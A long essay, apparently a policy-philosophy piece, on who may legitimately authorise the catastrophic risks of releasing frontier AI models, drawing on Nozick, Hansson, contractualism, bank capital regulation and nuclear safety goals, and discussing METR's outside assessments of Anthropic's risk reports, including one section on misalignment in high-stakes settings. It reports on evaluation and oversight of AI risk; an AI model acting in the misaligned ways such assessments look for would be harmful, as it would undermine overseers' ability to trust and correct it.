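If everyone had to consent to every risk of death, ordinary life would stop. Hansson notes that under such a rule, any resident of a town could veto everyone else's driving and neighbours could forbid one another to heat their houses with coal. The second premise therefore has to allow some justification other than consent.

Nozick asked how small the probability of a harm must be before imposing the risk no longer violates anyone's rights. One possible answer is a cut-off for expected harm, meaning the probability multiplied by the severity. People who believe in natural rights usually have no principled place to set that cut-off, because they think even a certain harm as small as the theft of a penny violates someone's rights. Philosophers are still working on the problem, and Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*,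 tries to defend a right against risk by distinguishing two ways of understanding how risky an act is.

Nozick considered three policies towards a risky act. A society could forbid it, allow it if those responsible compensate the people they harm, or allow it if they compensate everyone they expose to the risk.

Compensating only the people who are harmed does not make up for the fear that a risk causes. Someone who breaks an arm in a fall and wins $2,000 in court may feel lucky. But if a stranger announced that he might break that person's arm next month and would pay $2,000 if he did, the person would spend the month in dread. Others who received the same threat would be just as frightened, but would get nothing if their arms weren't broken. People who are killed cannot collect compensation either.

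Paying everyone exposed would be fairer but far harder to organise. For the hypothetical release with a 2 percent chance of disaster, the expected cost of $200 billion is about $25 for each of eight billion people. The developer's entire $20 billion gain would cover only $2.50 each.

Driving suits a simpler arrangement, which Nozick took from the legal scholar Charles Fried. People let one another impose normal risks of death in exchange for the freedom to do the same. Nozick thought this workable but somewhat unfair, because a child killed by a car dies before being able to benefit from driving.

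He was less tolerant of some dangerous businesses. If a society forbids an epileptic to drive, the people made safer owe that person something, such as the cost of taxis, because almost everyone drives and life without a car can be hard. But if it forbids a factory to use an especially dangerous process, the people living nearby owe the owner nothing, provided the owner has other ways to make a profit. A frontier developer is much more like the factory owner, because almost nobody trains frontier models and a company that has to withhold one can usually sell others.

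Someone must still decide which dangerous activities are worth allowing. Nozick observed that trains may endanger a passer-by as much as a forced game of Russian roulette with enough empty chambers, yet a society may allow the trains and forbid the game. Although he wanted the state to do very little, he saw nobody in a world without government who was entitled to make that decision for everyone, and he knew of no mechanism that would produce a good answer without such an authority.

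### Hansson's fair exchange of risks

Hansson starts from a *prima facie* right not to be exposed to risk by other people, meaning one that holds unless something overrides it. He then looks for a rule to determine when it is overridden.

The usual rule in risk analysis is that total benefits must outweigh total risks. This would allow a factory that makes Sweden richer while its neighbours bear all the damage to health. Requiring that the benefit to each exposed person outweigh the risk to that person would protect the neighbours, but it would also stop nearly all traffic, since a stranger's car journey doesn't benefit the pedestrian it endangers.

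Hansson therefore allows people to exchange risks. Drivers endanger one another, and each gains from a system that lets them all drive. The risks can differ in kind. A person may live beside a factory whose product they never buy, but use a product from a distant factory whose fumes someone else has to put up with. Both people can be better off under a system that allows both factories.

A system can benefit everyone and still be unjust, for example if one class does all the dangerous work and ends up only slightly better off than it would be outside society, while another class lives in comfort. Hansson's final rule excludes such a system by forbidding anyone to expose a person to a risk unless the exposure is part of an *equitable* social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage.

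AI might one day meet this standard. If models led to cheap medicines that reached nearly everyone, a farmer who had never used a chatbot could still have good reason to accept some risk from the models. But under Hansson's rule, somebody has to justify exposing that particular farmer, and large gains for software companies and their customers would not be enough.

If a fair share in the benefits is enough, the third premise is false if a developer can provide that share without asking anybody. But a developer controls only part of what people receive. Whether the farmer benefits also depends on patents, taxes, hospitals and the price of electricity. The developer would also be judging its own offer, and it profits if it finds the offer fair, so somebody else has to confirm that the exchange is fair.

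### Judging a risk before or after the outcome

Contractualism, which the philosopher T. M. Scanlon developed, is the theory that people should act on principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Each person may object only on their own behalf, and different people's complaints may not be added together. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, gives the example of killing one man, Bob, to spare ten million people slight discomfort. Killing him would be wrong because none of the ten million has a complaint nearly as strong as his.

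Contractualists disagree about how to treat a risk when nobody knows who will suffer. Under *ex ante* contractualism, each person's complaint depends on their prospects beforehand, so a one-in-1,000 chance of death counts a thousandth as much as certain death. Under *ex post* contractualism, it depends on how people will end up, so if it is almost certain that someone will die, that death counts in full, even though nobody can yet name the victim.

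In *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, Rüger (2018) criticises the *ex ante* view and describes a case that the philosopher Johann Frick uses to defend it. A virus will kill a million children unless they receive a vaccine. One vaccine saves them all but leaves each child with a paralysed leg. Another gives each child a 99.9 percent chance of full recovery and a 0.1 percent chance of death, so about 1,000 will die. *Ex post* contractualists choose the first vaccine because death is worse than a paralysed leg, while *ex ante* contractualists choose the second.

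Frick asks what someone who cared only about one child, Ann, would choose for her. Suppose a life in full health scores 10, a life with a paralysed leg scores 8, and death scores 0. The first vaccine gives Ann 8 and the second gives her 9.99 on average, and the same is true of every other child. Whatever happens, the person who chose the second vaccine can tell each family that it was the best choice for their child at the time.

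Rüger finds this argument seductive but thinks it would also justify unacceptable choices. In his counterexample, a villain has locked 26 hostages in glass boxes and will shoot at either the one weak box or the 25 strong ones. Shooting at the weak box would kill the person inside. Shooting at the strong ones would break the glass and disfigure the other 25, reducing the value of their lives from 10 to 9.5. If everyone can see that Zeta is in the weak box, contractualists save her. If the boxes are opaque, any hostage might be in the weak one, and the expected value of each hostage's life is 9.62 if the villain shoots at the weak box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others. *Ex ante* contractualists then have to let him kill somebody. Rüger cannot see why hiding the victim's identity should make that acceptable.

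A strict *ex post* contractualist would ban flying. Endörfer gives the example of debris that falls from aircraft and occasionally injures someone on the ground. If enough planes fly, such an injury is practically certain, and it is much worse than going without air travel. Endörfer thinks compensation can help avoid a ban, and argues that the *ex ante* view cannot explain why victims should be compensated in full. Suppose an Amish farmer who never flies has a one-in-a-million chance of losing an arm to debris, and then loses it. If fair compensation for the arm is $1 million, compensation for the risk alone would be $1.

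*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes a third view, that only objective chances, not mere ignorance, reduce a complaint. The victim's place in the opaque boxes is already fixed, so the person in the weak box would presumably keep a full complaint.

The dispute matters most for AI harms that are nearly certain to hit someone, such as fraud against people who have never used a model, and less for rare catastrophes. Endörfer calls a harm foreseeable only when it is close to certain that at least one person will suffer it, and allows that *ex post* contractualists may discount less likely harms. An attack with a yearly chance of one in 1,000 is far below that level. But contractualists who refuse to add up complaints have trouble explaining why a million deaths are worse than one, which is a serious weakness in a theory of catastrophic risk.

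Frick's argument gives developers their best moral defence. If AI improved each person's prospects despite the danger, a developer could say that releasing it was in everyone's interest. But while a parent could decide how bad a paralysed leg would be for Ann, a developer would have to estimate gains and losses for billions of people whose lives it knows little about. A few generous estimates could change the conclusion.

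### Depending on someone else's goodwill

The objection in *Dominating Risk Impositions* (Maheshwari and Nyholm, 2022) would hold even if the numbers were accurate. The paper uses an idea from republican political theory (unrelated to the American party) that a person is free only if nobody has unchecked power over them. A person subject to such power is dominated, whether or not anyone uses it. An enslaved person whose kind master lets them do as they like is still not free, because the master could change his mind.

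Maheshwari and Nyholm's main example is a test of self-driving cars in Chandler, Arizona, in 2018. Residents threw rocks at the cars and slashed their tyres. One car had nearly hit the O'Polka family's ten-year-old son, and his mother complained that nobody had asked whether the family wanted to be "part of their beta test". According to Maheshwari and Nyholm, companies had moved their tests from California to Arizona to avoid stricter safety rules, and the residents had no formal way to object. The cars did not injure the O'Polkas, but the companies could endanger them at will with little fear of punishment.

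The obvious objection is that all drivers would then dominate all pedestrians. Maheshwari and Nyholm accept that driving may involve some domination, but think its benefits usually outweigh this. They also think the degree of domination depends on how much is at stake and how well people can check the power over them. As a remedy, they suggest giving the people exposed a role in the decision, so that those people can challenge it and hold someone to account.

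This view explains what is wrong with relying on a careful developer. Reason was encouraged that AI companies had started to say no, but the same authority lets them say yes. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, quotes Anthropic as explaining that it dropped its earlier safety guarantee because unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Even if that decision was justified, the people who had relied on the guarantee could do nothing to keep it in place.

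The concept of domination can't be used to determine how much risk is too much, because a tiny risk can be dominating and a large one may not be if people have freely chosen it. Moving the decision to a government helps only if the government listens to the people exposed. In Arizona, state officials had approved the tests, and Maheshwari and Nyholm argue that the state's economic interests counted for more than the residents' objections.

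### A driver, a chemical plant and a bank

Driving is the easiest of the three cases to justify, because most people both impose the risk and benefit from it. Many everyday uses of AI are similar. Someone who writes a report with a model may pass a mistake on to a colleague, who may do the same to them next week. But even drivers do not choose how much danger they may cause. Legislators set speed limits, require a licence and usually make insurance compulsory, and a driver who feels safe at twice the limit still has to slow down. The case of driving therefore supports letting people impose some risks without individual consent, but not letting them set the limit themselves.

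A chemical plant beside a town is the closest match for the catastrophic risks of frontier AI, where a few companies decide what risks to take and could not repair the damage. The plant's owners collect the profits, and the residents may be poisoned if a tank bursts. Some residents may work at the plant or buy its products, but none can expose the owners to a similar danger in return. The residents are in some ways better off than the people exposed to AI. They know which plant threatens them, they can complain to the council that issues its permits, and those with enough money can move away.

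Depositors at a bank with insured deposits face little risk. If the bank fails, the deposit insurance scheme bears the loss, and perhaps taxpayers do too. Most taxpayers never individually agreed to this, but a legislature they can vote out created the scheme, and a supervisor checks the bank on their behalf. A frontier developer resembles the bank in that its owners keep the gains while other people bear any losses beyond its equity. But the developer lacks the arrangements that make this tolerable at a bank, and no insurance scheme could reverse a death the way it replaces a lost deposit.

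### What developers can say in reply

Developers can point out that people choose to use their products. ChatGPT had 100 million active users two months after its launch. *Objection 1* (2024) answers that consent normally means informed consent, and that using a chatbot does not amount to it. Someone who asks for help with a shopping list has not agreed to an increased risk of bioterrorism.

Even perfectly informed users could consent only for themselves. *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State* (Warren, 2026) states the principle that clearheaded and informed consent justifies what an institution does with respect to the person who consents. A subscriber's agreement therefore cannot cover a neighbour who has never opened an account.

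A second reply is that the law allows companies to develop AI. In a free society, people may generally do what the law does not forbid, and Nozick worried that banning every risk that someone could not pay for would leave little freedom. This reply has some force if a legislature has studied the danger and accepted it, because voters can then blame the legislators, but much less if the legislature has never considered the question. The lack of a legal limit on catastrophic risk does not authorise a company to choose its own.

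Developers also consult outsiders by hiring evaluators, publishing reports and inviting comments, all of which can expose mistakes. But a company that chooses whom to ask and may ignore the answer still makes the decision alone. If it gave a representative panel the power to block a release, the panel's approval might count as authorisation, at least from the people it represented. That would be an improvement, and the company would no longer set the risk tolerance by itself.

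The last reply is that a company with a public mission can act as a trustee. People sometimes manage other people's affairs without asking them each time. A trustee, for example, may invest a child's inheritance without the child knowing. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation and its trustees have no financial stake in it, which removes some of the ordinary reasons to take too much risk.

A child's trustee gets authority from whoever set up the trust and has to answer to a court if the money disappears. The people exposed to Anthropic's models did not appoint its trustees and cannot remove them. A large enough supermajority of the company's shareholders can also change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The comparison with a child's trustee would be much stronger if a legislature gave such trustees their powers and a court could enforce their duties to the public.

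If no public body is ready to authorise a developer, the argument, taken strictly, requires the developer to wait, possibly for years, while patients go without treatments that AI might have helped to find. This is a serious drawback of the conclusion, and a reason to create the public body quickly. Until one exists, a developer that goes ahead can at least publish the level of risk it has chosen and treat that level as provisional, though this would only reduce the wrong, not remove it.

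### People in other countries and people not yet born

A national government's authorisation may satisfy the second premise for that country's citizens. But several leading developers are based in the United States, which has only about 4 percent of the world's people. If an engineered disease killed people at random across the world, about 24 of every 25 victims would live elsewhere.

For people in other countries, an American permit is like a permit for a chemical plant on a border river. The upstream government may have held hearings and a fair vote, but the people downstream took no part in either. They still depend on a decision made by others, though a foreign government now makes it alongside the company. They may be somewhat safer, since governments have treaties to keep and neighbours to placate, but they have not authorised the risk.

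The all-affected principle holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should be able to take part in making it, which would give the people exposed a say. In *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, Beier and MacCarthy (2026) call, in a similar spirit, for rules that are international in scope and "elevate the voices" of people affected by AI. The principle is attractive because national borders have little to do with who would suffer in a global disaster.

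The principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it is hard to apply, because who is affected depends partly on what is decided. A release may affect billions of people, while a refusal may mainly affect the company and its customers, so nobody can draw up the list of voters until they know the result. Including everyone whom any of the options *could* affect avoids this problem, but then nearly everyone could claim a vote on nearly everything, since even an interest-rate decision in Washington can put someone in Brazil out of work.

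The principle also leaves open how much each person's voice should count. If 60 percent of voters would gain a slightly better chatbot and the other 40 percent would face most of the danger, a simple majority could impose the risk on the minority. Giving more votes to people with more at stake would help, but somebody would have to measure the stakes. If each person had a veto, the result would be the stalemate Hansson describes.

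One way to narrow the principle is to give a say only to people who face a risk of grave harm. This excludes the Brazilian worker in most cases and people with a mild preference in every case, but when the risk is a global catastrophe, it still includes everyone alive. In practice, governments would have to speak for them, and many governments do not answer to their own people. Patients waiting for a cure would also have a good case for inclusion, since delay could gravely harm them.

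People not yet born cannot vote, complain or appoint anyone to do it for them. A government could create an office to represent them, but they could never dismiss an official who represented them badly. Maheshwari and Nyholm admit that their account does not easily fit even children already alive. They discuss the twin girls whose genes the Chinese researcher He Jiankui edited when they were embryos, and suggest that the wrong in such cases may be a failure of care rather than a loss of freedom.

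This suggests judging the risk to future people by what they stand to gain and lose, since no procedure can give them a voice. On Hansson's terms, future people might benefit by inheriting medicines and wealth from AI, whereas the neighbours of a chemical plant may get nothing. But they would also inherit any lasting damage, and they cannot impose a risk in return. Extinction is harder to judge because it would prevent people from ever existing, and philosophers disagree about whether that wrongs anyone.

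A government cannot get full authorisation from everyone its decision exposes to risk. It can still give foreigners and future generations reasons they might accept, by counting a death abroad or in 50 years as heavily as one at home today, and by sharing the benefits with them. A country that did neither would be asking the rest of the world to accept its risk appetite, much as developers do now.

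## Estimating the risk and judging how much is too much

Any body that authorises a dangerous release, public or private, has to estimate how likely harm is and decide how much likelihood is too much. The likelihood is a question of fact, even when nobody can answer it well, but the acceptable level is a value judgement that depends on how people weigh lives, benefits and fairness. Developers who argue that only they understand their models are mostly talking about the likelihood of harm.

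Suppose a government asks a cancer specialist and an emergency planner to vote on whether to release a new model. Both accept the developer's estimate that release would create a one-in-1,000 chance each year of an attack that kills a million people, and both agree that the model would speed up medical research enough to save 5,000 lives a year. The specialist votes for release because the attack would kill an average of 1,000 people a year, fewer than the research would save. The planner votes against it, believing that no number of patients saved would make up for a million deaths at once, and that most of the dead would never have needed the treatments. They agree on the facts, so more tests would not settle their disagreement.

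The virologist agrees with the planner that nobody should accept more than a one-in-10,000 chance a year. But after years of growing viruses, the virologist thinks most attackers would fail in the laboratory and puts the chance at one in 50,000. The virologist therefore casts a second vote for release. More evidence could help here, because the virologist might switch sides if a trial showed that untrained volunteers could do the laboratory work with the model's help.

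The vote is two to one for release, but the two in favour disagree about how large the risk is and how much risk they would accept.

Estimating the risk also involves some value judgment. If the evidence is compatible with a risk anywhere from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000, an analyst who has to report a single number must decide whether overestimating or underestimating it would be worse. It is better to report the whole range and let whoever sets the acceptable level of risk decide how to treat the uncertainty.

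### What expertise and speed can justify

Developers have information about their models that nobody else has, including the training data, the unreleased versions and the records of what users tried to do. An outsider who sees only the finished product could easily miss a dangerous ability, or waste months looking for one that the model lacks. This is a good reason to let developers make the first estimate of the risk, but not to let them decide how much risk is acceptable. A developer can know that a filter stops 99 percent of attempts at misuse without knowing how large a chance of dying other people should tolerate.

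Developers also move faster than rule-makers. A law that names a particular biology test may be out of date before it takes effect, so developers, or a regulator with flexible powers, need to be able to change the tests and safeguards quickly. The acceptable level of risk needs updating much less often. A limit of one in 10,000 on the yearly chance of an attack that kills a million people would not need rewriting for each new model, since it does not depend on what a particular model can do.

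The uncertainty of the estimates is a harder problem. If honest estimates of the risk from one release range from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000, a court could not tell whether the developer had broken a legal limit of one in 10,000. This is a serious argument against a law that relies on a number alone. But the developer faces the same uncertainty, and whether to go ahead when the estimates fall on both sides of the limit is again a value judgement. A public body could make that judgement, for instance by requiring developers to wait until even the highest estimate is below the limit.

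The last part of the developers' case is that governments lack staff who understand the technology. This mostly affects the estimate of risk, since a regulator without experts cannot check one. It also affects the choice of an acceptable level to some extent, because officials who do not know what a limit would mean in practice might choose one that no model could meet, or one so loose that every model would pass and developers would have an official excuse. A government therefore has reason to hire or borrow experts before it sets a limit. Until it has them, developers will in practice choose the level, but their claim to that role is temporary.

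### Two proposals for the meantime

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) argues that regulators are "the most legitimate actors" to define risk thresholds, but that companies should start defining their own now. A company would first set a risk threshold, such as the largest acceptable increase in the chance that criminals use its model to cause a given amount of damage. It would then trace the steps from a model's capabilities to the harm and work out how capable the model would have to be for the risk to pass that threshold. This gives the company a capability threshold, which it can test for directly.

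Without first estimating the risk, a company may accept very different risks by accident. It might stop at a one-in-100,000 chance of a biological attack but tolerate a one-in-1,000 chance of an equally deadly cyberattack, only because different teams wrote the two tests. Measuring both risks in the same units would expose the difference.

Koessler and colleagues want companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds for now, because estimates of AI risk are still so unreliable. Companies would treat the estimated risk as one consideration among several, rather than use risk thresholds as a strict pass-or-fail test. Risk thresholds could play a larger part if the estimates improve.

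Fixing the threshold beforehand makes it harder for a company to decide, after the tests, that whatever risk it has found is acceptable. But, as Koessler and colleagues acknowledge, it also gives the company a reason to produce artificially low estimates. Three value judgements also remain: how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safeguards should count, and what to do about uncertainty.

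*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) likewise gives the decision to regulators, acting through "democratically legitimate processes", as aviation authorities do when they limit how often aircraft may fail catastrophically. Until regulators act, developers should state a risk tolerance openly, consult the public about it and justify any significant departure from what other industries accept. Developers already set a tolerance when they choose their safeguards, and stating it openly could let outsiders see it.

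The framework connects the tolerance, the model's ability and the strength of the safeguards, so fixing any two determines the third. In the earlier example, 1,000 people a year seek a model's help with a biological weapon, and a filter that stops 99.9 percent of them keeps the yearly chance of an attack at one in 10,000. If that is the tolerance and the next model makes each person who gets through ten times as likely to succeed, the filter must stop 99.99 percent. A developer that keeps the old filter accepts ten times the risk, even if its written policy stays the same.

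This proposal is stricter than the advice from Koessler and colleagues because the developer commits to staying below a stated level of risk, but the developer still picks that level. Purely to illustrate the format, Campos and colleagues give a tolerance of at most a 10 percent chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. If a developer adopted this tolerance and only just met it every year, the chance of at least one such attack within ten years would be about 65 percent. Publishing a tolerance is useful because it lets people object, but a developer could still publish a very bad one.

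Developers have done little of what either proposal asks. They scored low on defining a risk tolerance in the comparison by Stelling and colleagues. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company did not plan to release the more powerful internal model it called Model 2, but it was not slowing development broadly. Because Anthropic had stated no tolerance, outsiders could not tell how much further the estimate would have to rise before the company stopped.

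Risk thresholds would deserve a larger role if risk estimates were better, but the estimates have been slow to improve. METR (2026), an outside evaluator, reviewed Anthropic's argument from February 2026 that there was very little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research. The argument relied partly on a survey of how staff used the models. METR criticised the small sample and the framing of the questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on that evidence alone, but it agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model. Anthropic's conclusion was probably right, but a regulator could hardly have enforced a limit using the reasons the company gave.

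### How an estimate can move a fixed standard

Bank regulators have tried to set the acceptable level of risk publicly while leaving firms to estimate the risk. Basel II, an international agreement on bank capital that the Basel Committee published in 2004, set the standard that a bank's capital should cover its loan losses in all but one year in 1,000. With their supervisors' permission, banks could use their own models to estimate how likely each borrower was to default. More advanced banks could also estimate how much they would lose if a borrower defaulted. A formula then turned these estimates into a capital requirement.

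This division of labour seems sensible, since banks know their borrowers and the public has an interest in how often banks fail. But the two parts were never fully separate. In a 2005 note explaining the formula, the Basel Committee wrote that it had chosen such a high standard partly to protect against errors in the banks' estimates.

A hypothetical bank with €100 million of loans to companies shows how much those errors matter. Each borrower has a 1 percent chance of defaulting within a year, and the bank loses 45 percent of what it lent to any borrower that defaults. For loans of average length, the Basel II formula requires about €7.4 million of capital. If the bank's model wrongly estimates the chance of default at 0.5 percent, the requirement falls to about €5.6 million.

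By changing an estimate, the bank has raised the true chance that losses exceed what it has set aside from one in 1,000 to about one in 250, roughly quadrupling the risk to its creditors. This calculation uses the formula's own assumptions but leaves out its adjustment for the length of the loans. The regulator has not changed the standard, and the bank appears to meet it.

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, by Behn, Haselmann and Vig (working paper 2016, *Journal of Finance* 2022), examines whether this happened in Germany. German banks started using their own models for capital requirements in 2007, but they moved their loans over in stages. For several years, the same bank therefore held some loans under its own models and others under the older approach, where its own estimates did not affect the requirement. The researchers could compare the two groups within the same bank over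 the same period, so a general recession or reckless management could not easily explain the difference.

The banks' models underestimated default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage point. Loans made under the model-based approach defaulted more often and lost more money than other loans, although banks had to hold less capital against them. This could be an honest mistake, for example if the models relied on data from unusually good years. But the banks also charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests their lending staff knew about the extra risk even though the estimates for the regulator did not show it. The underestimates were also larger at banks that had more to gain from them.

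Plosser and Santos took a different approach in *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (2018), comparing the risk estimates that US banks made separately when they lent jointly to the same large company. Since the borrower is the same, differences between the estimates must come from the banks. Banks with less capital tended to report lower risk, and this remained true when the study compared a bank with itself over time. Reporting lower risk reduces the capital a bank is required to hold, which gives banks that are short of capital a motive to report low estimates.

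In 2017 the Basel Committee agreed to limit how far a bank can lower its capital requirement by using its own risk estimates. The requirement is based on the bank's risk-weighted assets. Under the new rules, the total calculated with the bank's own models must be at least 72.5 percent of the total under the regulators' standard method. A similar rule for AI would require certain safeguards for every AI model above a given level of ability, even if the developer estimated that the risk was negligible without them. Such a rule would sometimes waste money on a harmless model, but it would limit the damage when a developer's estimate was conveniently low.

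An AI developer's risk estimates are harder to check than a bank's. Companies default every year, so a bank that predicts too few defaults will eventually see its error. If a developer puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at one in 100,000 and the truth is one in 1,000, decades will probably pass before anything exposes the mistake, and by then it will be too late for a correction to help. Outsiders therefore have to examine the developer's reasoning and data beforehand.

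### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most thorough examination of this kind so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It measured how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own AI development, but did not estimate the chance of a catastrophe. Faster development affects that chance because it leaves people less time to find and fix a model's faults before its successor arrives. Anthropic's safety framework also sets a threshold for this acceleration, at roughly double the normal rate of progress.

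The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about fifteen interviews and took no payment. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of the data they saw, which covered the main stages of training, computing power, test scores for unreleased models and Anthropic's forecasts for a future model. They did not ask to try the unreleased models.

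This was far more access than usual. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which METR published in October, relied solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could also have vetoed the review, although it removed nothing.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is an index that combines a model's scores on many tests, but the result depends a good deal on how METR analysed the index.

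| What METR estimated | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Growth in the index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, under other reasonable assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The same, with other developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgement, using all the evidence | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

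The confidence interval in the first row covers only the uncertainty in the models' scores, not the choice of models or assumptions, so the range in the second row is wider. METR's best guess was that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration, but it called this figure substantially uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration.

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version, which METR could read, was less definite. In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said that an overall factor above two seemed "plausible". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading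 indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number. It mattered because Anthropic had set its threshold at 2, and when a company reports a figure just below its own threshold, people may suspect that it wanted to stay below it. The bank studies make that suspicion reasonable, but they aren't evidence of what Anthropic's staff intended. Anthropic did let METR read the more candid version.

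In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as the assessment, METR agreed with Anthropic that its models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the early warning threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, concluded from the published version that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by November. Cotra notes that Anthropic had just written in its application to sell shares that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In the amended filing of 10 November, which Zinner quotes, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, but based this on what it expected from future models. All of them were arguing about a factual question, how fast research was moving. METR's agreement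 that the risk was low does not settle whether it was low enough for the people exposed to it.

Outsiders cannot properly check even the factual part. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR disclosed that the company had removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts. Cotra notes that METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI were also removed. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached any conclusion about it.

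Anthropic said it redacted the details because they could help other developers move faster. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to verify. Anthropic's explanation is credible, and if it is right, publishing the details in full would have added to the danger METR was investigating. But they are also commercially valuable, so Anthropic would have had a reason to remove them even if they were harmless.

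A public authority could read the evidence without publishing it. Mowshowitz, following a suggestion from the journalist Kelsey Piper, suggests that Congress ask to see the full assessment and subpoena Anthropic. Behn, Haselmann and Vig could test German banks' estimates because the banks must report their larger loans to the central bank, whether or not the results will embarrass them. METR, by contrast, depended on an invitation, and it acknowledged that its willingness to criticise the redactions might affect its future access to companies.

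In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it now plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. The evaluators would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor measures such as how much of the company's AI research is done by AI. Their tasks do not include deciding how much risk Anthropic may take.

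## How a public body can set a tolerable level

Governments have set tolerable levels of risk for dangerous industries for decades. Behrens and Özcan found in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* that public agencies commonly define the acceptable risk in nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation, and that companies have to prove they meet it.

An agency can limit the probability that a person dies, or require firms whose failure would do the most damage to fail less often than others. It can specify a shock that a system has to survive, or tell officials to weigh benefits against risks. A legislature could use any of these methods for frontier AI, but each leaves part of the value judgement to someone else.

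### A probability of death

American regulators licensed nuclear reactors for years without saying how much risk remained. That changed after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*. The commission, which licenses civilian reactors, published its safety goals in 1986. Under these goals, people living near a plant should bear "no significant additional risk to life and health", and the risk to society should be no greater than that from competing ways of generating electricity.

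The NRC attached two numbers to these goals. For an average person within a mile of a nuclear plant, the risk of a prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1 percent of the risk from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of a fatal cancer from the plant should be at most 0.1 percent of the fatal cancer risk from all other causes. At American death rates of the time, these limits came to annual risks of about one in 2 million for prompt death and one in 500,000 for fatal cancer.

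The NRC took seven years to settle on these figures. Its advisory committee on reactor safety circulated trial numbers in 1980, and the industry made rival proposals. The Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade group, suggested a limit of one in 100,000 a year, looser than the one the NRC chose. Two workshops in 1981 included public interest groups and universities as well as companies. The NRC then published a draft for comment, revised it, and spent two years comparing the revised draft with decisions the agency had already made.

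The goals are precise, but they were not a regulation. They influenced later regulatory decisions, and NRC staff use them mainly to judge whether the rules are strict enough. A plant can't get a licence just by meeting them.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, uses probabilities more broadly. It first published its approach for nuclear power stations in 1988, after a public inquiry into a proposed reactor recommended that it do so. In 1999 it published a draft covering other industries and received more than 150 responses, many on behalf of several organisations. It published the final version, *Reducing risks, protecting people*, in 2001.

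| Risk | Intolerable above | Broadly acceptable below |
|---|---|---|
| Death of a worker | 1 in 1,000 a year | 1 in a million a year |
| Death of a member of the public | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in a million a year |
| One accident at a major industrial site that kills 50 or more people | 1 in 5,000 a year | No figure |

Between the upper and lower limits, a company must keep reducing the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* applies this requirement to sites that handle dangerous chemicals. (ALARP stands for "as low as reasonably practicable".) HSE also distinguishes "tolerable" from "acceptable". Society puts up with a tolerable risk to get certain benefits, and some people may still object to it.

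Limits on each person's risk work poorly for global catastrophes. If an attack killed a million people at random out of eight billion, each person's yearly risk would stay within HSE's limit of one in 10,000 even if the attack had an 80 percent chance of happening every year. The NRC's two numbers have the same problem, because neither depends on how many people an accident kills.

The NRC's advisers had tried to close that gap in 1980. They proposed raising the number of early deaths in an accident to the power of 1.2, so a million deaths at once would count as almost 16 million separate ones. The weighting would have supported the emergency planner who voted against a release with a one-in-1,000 yearly chance of a million deaths. The expected harm would count as almost 16,000 deaths a year instead of 1,000, far more than the 5,000 lives that faster medical research would save. The NRC left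 the weighting out of its own proposal in 1982.

The NRC's goals also exclude sabotage, because the commission saw no basis for measuring how likely it was. Much of the danger from frontier AI comes from deliberate misuse, so an AI regulator could not leave misuse out of its goals.

### Equal expected harm

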